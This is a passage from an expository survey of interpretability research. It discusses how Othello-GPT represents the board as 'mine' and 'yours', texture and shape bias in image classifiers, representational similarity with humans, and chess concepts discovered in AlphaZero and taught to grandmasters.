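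The labels "mine" and "yours" make legal moves easier to work out. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and Black's legal moves would become White's if every disc changed color, so one rule can cover both players. For example, C1 is legal if it is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine. If the model used black and white instead, it would need a version of the rule for each player and would have to check whose turn it was. The neuron that Nanda noticed seems to follow this rule. The labels also suit the way the model collects information, because some attention heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's.

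Human players also think about their own discs and the opponent's, but they usually play one side, so for them "mine" means the same color all game.

### Why the first probe failed

A disc is white when exactly one of two statements is true: "the disc is mine" and "it is Black's turn". This is the two-switch problem from the first section. No weighted sum can solve it, which is also why a single feature in Claude could not detect sums ending in 5 directly from the last digits. A linear probe for color therefore had to fail, however clearly the model represented "mine". Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe succeeded by reading whose disc it was and whose turn it was, then combining the two. If so, the nonlinear step was in the probe rather than in the model's representation.

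The linear probe's 75% accuracy for color gives no evidence that the model tracks flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a baseline that uses only who placed each disc and ignores all the flips. It reached 80% for color, while the linear probe reached 74% in this comparison. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

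Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The original negative result was correct about black and white but misleading about how the model represents the board. When a probe fails, the network may lack the information, or it may represent it in terms that nobody has tried. Researchers found the clue in this case by looking at individual neurons, which supports the argument for starting from a network's own parts. They still needed a probe with the right labels to prove how the model represents the board.

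The better labels were not obvious in advance. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the representation would turn out to be linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected it to be truly nonlinear.

But the model's concept was easy to translate once someone had found it, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white. Editing the board became simpler too. Adding one vector at each layer changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, about as good as the original method, and erasing a disc left only 0.02. Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours and found the model, which had seemed alien, much clearer in the new terms. Othello is a favorable case, however, because a short program can calculate the true board after any list of moves. Researchers can therefore test new labels immediately, which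 they can't do for a concept that nobody knows how to calculate.

The model's representation of the board may have more structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) points out that squares and colors are distinct concepts, and that a collection of separate linear probes doesn't capture this distinction.

The finding seems to hold for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that they learned similar features of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules, for example by making enclosed discs disappear instead of flip. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked in every version. When a model learned two versions at once, directions from one game's probe could edit the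 model's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as directions from that game's own probe.

### One procedure or many local rules

Othello-GPT has to assemble each board from the moves and from partial results, because it can't update the previous board after each move as a person would. A game can last 60 moves, but the model has eight layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The board is complete about halfway through the layers, so by the time the finished board for move 20 is available, the layers that build the board for move 21 have already run.

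*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model tracks the board with many local rules, much like the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic. One neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just taken the top square of a particular column and the two squares below it are occupied. It then pushes the model's representation of the second, third and fourth squares of that column towards "yours". This update can be wrong about which discs flipped, because the neuron responds to whether the squares are occupied but not to who owns the discs. Later layers correct the mistakes. The rule also applies only to that column, whereas a person would use the same rule anywhere on the board. A reply to the post suggests that such a collection of rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

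In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

Singh and colleagues also ablated the neurons whose rules matched one line of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the center, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different line made the move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the patterns in their descriptions. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and they conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. As one candidate, they cite the circuits in *Exploring how OthelloGPT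 computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), which carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't fit their kind of rule.

The model may also have ways to find legal moves without using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the complete board and the correct set of legal moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, a cruder test may be enough, such as whether a square is empty and has certain neighbors. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the model probably uses the board alongside such shortcuts. The evidence so far favors several overlapping mechanisms over a single procedure for updating the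 board.

### Whether the board is coherent

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They propose two stricter tests:

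- **Compression.** If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** If two lists lead to different positions, the model should accept the continuations that are legal in one but not the other only where they are legal.

Othello-GPT does well on these tests when trained on random games but badly when trained on championship games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount in *From States to Dynamics* that the championship model may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. The two training sets differ in both size and style of play, so the comparison doesn't show which matters.

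The championship model had also done worse on the original measures, with more illegal moves and less accurate probes. A model of taxi routes in Manhattan is a clearer warning, because it passed the usual tests. Nearly all the turns it predicted were possible, and its activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map its predictions implied, the map contained streets that could not exist, and the model's route planning broke down when they added detours.

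The model trained on random Othello games is not perfect either. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, a stricter test than checking only its top prediction, and found that the total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. This fits the earlier finding that probes read the board less accurately near the end. Linear probes could also distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, enclosing no discs, and playing out of turn. Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations can make the model break a particular rule, which they leave to future work.

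## Image classifiers compared with human vision

A short program can check any proposed label for a square on an Othello board, but nobody can write down exact rules for which pictures show a cat. Researchers mostly compare image classifiers with people by looking at how each responds to altered pictures and which pictures each treats as similar.

### A cat with elephant skin

In the 2010s, most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in a picture. Many researchers thought these networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into the shape of a whole object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this on four networks, using pictures in which shape and texture match different categories. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than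 a million labeled photos in 1,000 categories.

Researchers made 1,280 test pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A saliency map would not have revealed this difference, because it only highlights pixels.

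The same architecture can learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted photos. It chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Its top five predictions included the right label for 82.6% of ordinary photos, while the original network's top five included it for only 16.4% of repainted photos.

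Classifying ordinary ImageNet photos may not require much use of shape. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network that classifies images using small local features and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, the right label was among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. Some of the features it used were not part of the object. It identified the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers holding it, because anglers often pose with their catch. This cue helps on ImageNet but would not help identify a tench in a river.

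BagNet shows that local patches are enough to do well on ImageNet. An ordinary network can also combine distant parts of a picture, so it may use their arrangement even though BagNet does well without it.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with the cat-and-elephant experiment. The "texture" also included color and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so more of the picture matched the texture category than the shape category. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

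Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photos. To disrupt shape, they cut each photo into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which leaves the texture inside each piece intact. To reduce texture, they smoothed away fine detail but kept the main edges. Twenty people and several networks classified the photos, and the table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept.

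| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on pictures with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

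The basic ResNet-50 failed on the 6 × 6 shuffle but handled the smoothed photos, the opposite of what we would expect if it depended mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, such as the outlines of parts. However, shuffling also creates artificial edges, which could themselves cause errors.

Both results can be right, because a network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still do badly when shape is missing. But it no longer makes sense to treat texture bias as a general property of image classifiers. Better training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle, and CLIP came within about three percentage points of people on all three tests.

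### Patterns that people cannot see

Changes to a photo's pixels that are too small for a person to notice can make a network label a dog as a cat. Researchers call the altered photo an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the network is responding to real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had regarded such examples as malfunctions. These patterns, which they called non-robust features, predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

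"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a test in which researchers trained a new network on slightly altered photos with labels that would look wrong to a person. If the changes to a photo of a dog had made another network classify it as a cat, they labeled it "cat". The new network still did well on ordinary photos with correct labels, so the tiny changes must have contained something that also occurs in real photos of cats.

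Later papers narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts that people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features at all and instead exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Non-robust features are therefore evidence that networks can use patterns people miss, but a strange mistake doesn't always mean that a network has used one.

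### Easy questions that current models get wrong

Current models can discuss pictures, but they still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy, often because of errors in perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something not directly visible, and 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models' perception.

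Models do worst when they have to scan a picture or combine its parts. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported that the best of six models solved 10.6% of 85 tasks, such as counting connected shapes, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since replaced those six. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can join local cues into a whole. The best model scored 88% on one type of picture, compared with 71% for people, but only 18% on another type, compared with 89% for people. Only seven people took this test, so the human figures are uncertain.

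### Comparing similarities

Two systems can also agree on every label and still organize the pictures differently. Comparing their activations directly is difficult because neuron 12 in one network has no counterpart in another network or in a brain. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the distances between pictures within each system, testing whether pictures that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

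Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations are (0, 0) for a picture of an orange, (1, 0) for a basketball, (0, 3) for a banana and (4, 4) for a truck. People rate how different the two pictures in each pair are on a scale from 0 to 10. The first step is to rank the distances between the network's activations from smallest to largest, and then do the same for the human ratings.

| Pair | People's rating (rank) | Distance in the network (rank) |
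|---|---|---|
| Orange, banana | 2 (1) | 3.00 (2) |
| Orange, basketball | 5 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
| Basketball, truck | 6 (3) | 5.00 (5) |
| Banana, basketball | 7 (4) | 3.16 (3) |
| Banana, truck | 8 (5) | 4.12 (4) |
| Orange, truck | 9 (6) | 5.66 (6) |

The second step is to correlate the ranks. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the squared differences add up to 8, and with six pairs the correlation is

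ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (6 × 35) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77.

A score of 1 would mean identical ranks, and unrelated systems average about 0. Real studies use thousands of pictures and usually a different measure of distance, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

The score of 0.77 is high, but a single score for all the pairs can hide disagreement about the most important ones. If asked for the odd one out among the orange, the banana and the basketball, people would pick the basketball, while the network would group the orange with the basketball and pick the banana.

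Even a perfect score would not show how the two systems arrived at their distances. If a Clock network and a Pizza network placed the numbers on the same circles, the distances between numbers would match exactly, even though the networks add in different ways. Likewise, a network that uses outlines and one that uses textures such as fur and metal could both place cats near dogs and cars near trucks. Telling them apart would require a picture in which shape and texture conflict, such as the cat with elephant skin.

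Many studies also stretch or rotate a network's representation to fit human data before comparing the two, which makes a high score easier to reach. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such a comparison can identify the right model when the answer is known. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, used one model to generate artificial choices, and then fitted all 20 to those. The model that generated the choices came out best in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with millions of choices. This result doesn't apply to the version of the analysis without fitting.

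### Which dimensions people and networks share

Some studies try to identify the separate properties that make a network treat objects as similar. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner et al., 2025) found that a network's similarities between objects depended on both what the objects look like and what kind of thing they are. Appearance clearly dominated in the network, but not in people. The invented network that grouped the orange with the basketball is an extreme case of relying on appearance.

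Dimensions shared by models and people are easier to find when every picture shows the same kind of thing. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photos and converted the ratings into positions in an eight-dimensional space. For GPT-4o, the positions correlated with people's at 0.93 for lightness, 0.86 for grain size and 0.91 for shininess, but at only 0.32 for red-green hue. The correlation for hue rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed ten dimensions, because the ratings contained information about hue that eight dimensions could not fully capture.

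A space built from GPT-4o's similarity ratings also predicted how people sort rocks into categories better than one built from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model captures a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. However, the models gave their ratings as answers, so the study doesn't show how they represent rocks internally.

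### Eight labels instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that learning very coarse distinctions can make a network more human-like than learning finer ones. They took the representations of ImageNet photos from an existing network, such as CLIP, found the direction in which they varied most, and split the photos into two equal halves along it. Splitting along the next two directions as well gave eight classes. They then trained new networks from scratch on these classes alone.

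The comparison used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by about 12,000 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. The network trained on eight classes matched people's similarity judgments better than the same network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and better than every larger model tested, including CLIP. It was closer to people for 82% of the objects. Networks trained on coarse classes with only 1% of the photos still beat the 1,000-category network.

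Eight handmade classes, based on whether something is natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors, also produced representations that matched brain activity better than those from the 1,000 categories. This suggests that the result isn't fully explained by the labels having come from a network already trained on images. Classes based on raw pixel values produced representations that matched brain activity less well than those of an untrained network.

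The result also shows that these scores depend heavily on broad categories. In people's similarity judgments, objects cluster strongly into groups such as animals, food and vehicles, and a network can score well by reproducing those groups. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognizing particular things, as people do, requires more than a network can learn from eight classes.

### The case for convergence

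The differences described so far might disappear as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and it compares those shadows to pictures and text, which both come from the same world. If the hypothesis is right, researchers who understand one capable model will already know much about others.

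Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favor simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world made of separate events. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

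PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If "beach" and "sea" occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. One common training method teaches a network to distinguish pairs that occurred together from random pairs. In the idealized world, the best solution gives events a and b vectors whose dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is PMI(a, b) plus a constant. If cameras and text both record every event without losing information, the same events occur together in both, so networks trained on pictures and on text should learn the same similarities.

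Research on color gives some support to this. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colors are to each other, first from how often they appear near each other in photos, and separately from language models. Both sets of similarities roughly matched the ones people perceive.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption according to the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbors matched. Chance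 would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement or major differences.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photos. The correlation between a model's performance and its similarity to the brain was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, found that vision models that generalize better are more similar to each other and to the human brain.

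### The replies

Part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some common similarity scores rise with the number of activations in a layer, even when the two representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and measured how high the scores got by chance.

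After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure that uses all the distances at once, while agreement about nearest neighbors hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that models converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are. Shen and colleagues used a measure that rises with size on models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, so size alone may explain part of their correlation. Yu and colleagues first reduced every model to 300 dimensions, which should avoid most of this problem.

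Agreement about neighbors also turned out to be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbors of a car may be the other cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the neighbor score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both are reasonable neighbors. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well in the large collection, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62.

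Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction may have been agreement about broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement also rose with better language models, but it leveled off for recent ones when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

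Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that more scale won't close the gap. A linear map can translate one representation into another only if every relation of the form "zebra = horse + stripes" that holds in the first also holds in the second. They tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", on word vectors and on averaged vectors for photos of the same things. The right answer was among the ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model tested, and less than 45% of the time for every vision model. The difference is partly because photos can't easily show some relations, such as Paris being the capital of France.

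They link this mismatch to mistakes by models that combine vision and language. Such a model can fail to recognize something that its vision and language parts each represent, if that thing was missing from the pictures and text used to connect the two parts. Models whose parts were better aligned made fewer mistakes, but this correlation could have other causes.

Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that models can converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information. Researchers still dispute how much that limit matters in practice. The evidence supports convergence on broad categories much better than on finer distinctions. Similarly, different language models' number vectors contain the same waves but differ in how easily the last digit can be read from them.

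There is also a philosophical objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds no reason to think they are approaching an underlying truth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity measures cannot determine what a representation is about. For example, if every horse in the data stands in a field, two networks could agree perfectly on the similarities between the photos even if one represents horses and the other represents fields.

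### Why networks and people differ

The training objective is the cause with the cleanest evidence. When Mehta and Bonner changed only the labels and kept the architecture and photos the same, a network's similarities between images became closer to people's.

The training data also affects which features a network relies on. Repainting the training photos made ResNet-50 classify by shape instead of texture. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on different kinds of image and found that it relied most on texture for satellite photos and heavily on color for several kinds of medical image. This makes sense, since fields and housing estates have distinctive textures, and color helps to diagnose skin disease.

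The role of architecture is harder to isolate. DeiT kept three times as much accuracy as EfficientNet after the 6 × 6 shuffle, but the two networks also differ in training and size. Mehta and Bonner found a clearer effect in the parts of the brain that process an image first. An untrained convolutional network matched a macaque's primary visual cortex better than any of the trained networks did, so its structure alone must produce much of that similarity.

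People also learn by using their bodies. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it, which is largely warmth for a tick and echoes for a bat. They also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that what an animal can do shapes what it perceives. A person learns about cups by reaching for them and about rooms by walking through them, while a classifier learns from still photos that people chose to take.

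This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the body while keeping the data and training the same. The nearest evidence is a study, cited by Huh and colleagues, of children born blind who later gained sight and quickly learned to match shapes they saw with shapes they knew by touch. It suggests that experience with both senses helps connect them, but it doesn't rule out that a system without a body could learn the same connections from enough data.

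## Chess concepts found in AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Image classifiers learn from photos that people took and labels that people wrote, so we would expect them to share some concepts with people. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games, and became far stronger than any person.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The search procedure uses the network to explore many continuations before choosing a move.

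### Human concepts without human games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in the network. They took some concepts from the code of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, and wrote code for 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained separate probes for each layer of the network and for different points in its training.

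The probes could read many of these concepts from the finished network, though not perfectly. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network did worse, so training must have made the concepts easier to read.

The researchers also tested which concepts predicted the network's estimate of who was winning. Material (the value of the pieces each side has) and space became useful predictors by 2,000 training steps. King safety and mobility became useful after 8,000 steps and were much stronger predictors from 32,000. When the researchers predicted the estimate from only the number of each kind of piece, the best-fitting piece values approached those in chess textbooks.

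Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material and that later versions improved mainly in king safety. His account supports the same order of learning.

AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from people's. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White almost always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players later tried more alternatives. AlphaZero started training with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely, then narrowed them down. By the end of training, its choices were still more varied than those of top players in the late twentieth century.

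Separate training runs also led AlphaZero to prefer different moves. Players regard two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, as about equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two other runs strongly favored the other reply. A preference in one trained network is therefore not necessarily a discovery about chess.

Most of the human concepts became readable in the first half of the network. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers, and suggested that studying them would require new ways to discover concepts.

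### From two lines of play to a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero without starting from human labels, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They assumed that a concept may explain why AlphaZero's search favors one line of play over another, and that the network represents this concept as a direction in its activations.

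They began with positions where the finished AlphaZero and a slightly weaker, earlier version chose different moves. In each one, they compared the line that the search preferred with a clearly worse one. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the better and worse lines, the concept vector v is the solution to

minimize Σᵢ |vᵢ|, with v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The condition requires the better line to score at least as high as the worse one at every step. Minimizing the sum favors a vector with few nonzero entries, which should leave out irrelevant information. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

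Taken literally, the condition allows a vector of zeros, so the calculation also needs some minimum gap. Here is an invented example with three activations, two steps and a minimum gap of 1:

| Step | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The first activation is higher in the better line at both steps, so it is enough by itself. The second is higher at one step and lower at the other. A single pair of lines could differ in many unrelated ways, so the researchers added comparisons with worse lines that branched off later.

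### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This procedure produced many vectors, including some for familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the earlier version to copy the final version's move probabilities in some of these positions and tested it on the rest.

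For comparison, the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. That student improved much less, so the gain did not come only from copying a stronger player. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from either set:

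novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a vector only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The filter measures what is common in games, which can differ from what people know. Players may understand an idea but avoid the positions where it matters because those positions are risky or hard to play. A positive score is therefore a reason to show the concept to experts, who can judge whether it is new.

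### The experiment with four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept in each test. The experiment had three phases:

1. The players spent two hours choosing moves and writing down their thoughts.
2. They spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles.
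3. They spent two hours on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written comments contained no faulty reasoning.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
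| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the gains and losses they list imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average is less certain than they report.

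The larger problem is that the study had no control group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for quiet, counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with such experienced players. They could have tested it by giving other grandmasters solutions to random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student network. Kramnik had also helped study AlphaZero before, and because the scores are anonymous, readers can't tell whether that affected his results.

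The players described some of the ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one plan as "not natural". They didn't always agree that AlphaZero's move was best. In one position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, and a grandmaster objected that other moves also drew but gave the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero had learned by playing an equally strong opponent, so its training did little to reward moves that invite mistakes. Some of its unusual moves may therefore be no better than a human player's and simply reflect a different objective.

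### Provoking a pawn move

In one published position, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster who saw it moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, inviting Black to attack it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then goes to e3, and the only difference from the grandmaster's plan is that Black's pawn stands on h6.

That difference matters in the following line:

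| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6 |
| 10 | Bishop back to e3 | Castles |
| 11 | Knight takes knight on d4 | Pawn takes knight |
| 12 | Queen takes pawn on d4 | Knight to g4 |
| 13 | Pawn takes knight on g4 | Bishop takes queen |
| 14 | Bishop takes bishop | |

Black's knight move on move 12 opens a line for the bishop to attack White's queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, giving up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together. With Black's pawn on h6, the black king is exposed and White is better, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

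Players already know about provoking a pawn weakness, but Schut and colleagues think it is new to do so in preparation for a queen sacrifice that helps only in the long run. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions how much the players learned about concepts. It suggests that people often recognize an idea but miss a critical move later in the line, so AlphaZero's advantage may be in calculation.

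That plausibly explains why the grandmaster missed the move at first. It explains less well why the same player improved from zero to two correct out of four puzzles on this concept, since nobody becomes much better at calculating in a few hours. But four puzzles are too few to rule out luck, and a general habit of looking for strange moves could also have helped.

### Understanding a concept that has no name

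Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to someone else, who can then use it on a new problem. By this definition, a player can understand a concept without being able to describe it. People already learn chess in a similar way, by solving many puzzles on one theme.

The researchers tried to describe the concept behind the bishop move. They compared its vector with vectors for named concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare to advance the pawns in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Their description may be incomplete, or the vector may combine several ideas.

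Matching AlphaZero's moves is only indirect evidence that a player has learned the concept, because there can be several sound reasons to play a good move. In a more direct test, players would sort new positions by whether the concept applies, and researchers would compare their answers with the vector's scores. The vector can score any position, much as the true board could be used to check proposed labels in Othello, but nobody knows whether the vector represents one coherent idea.

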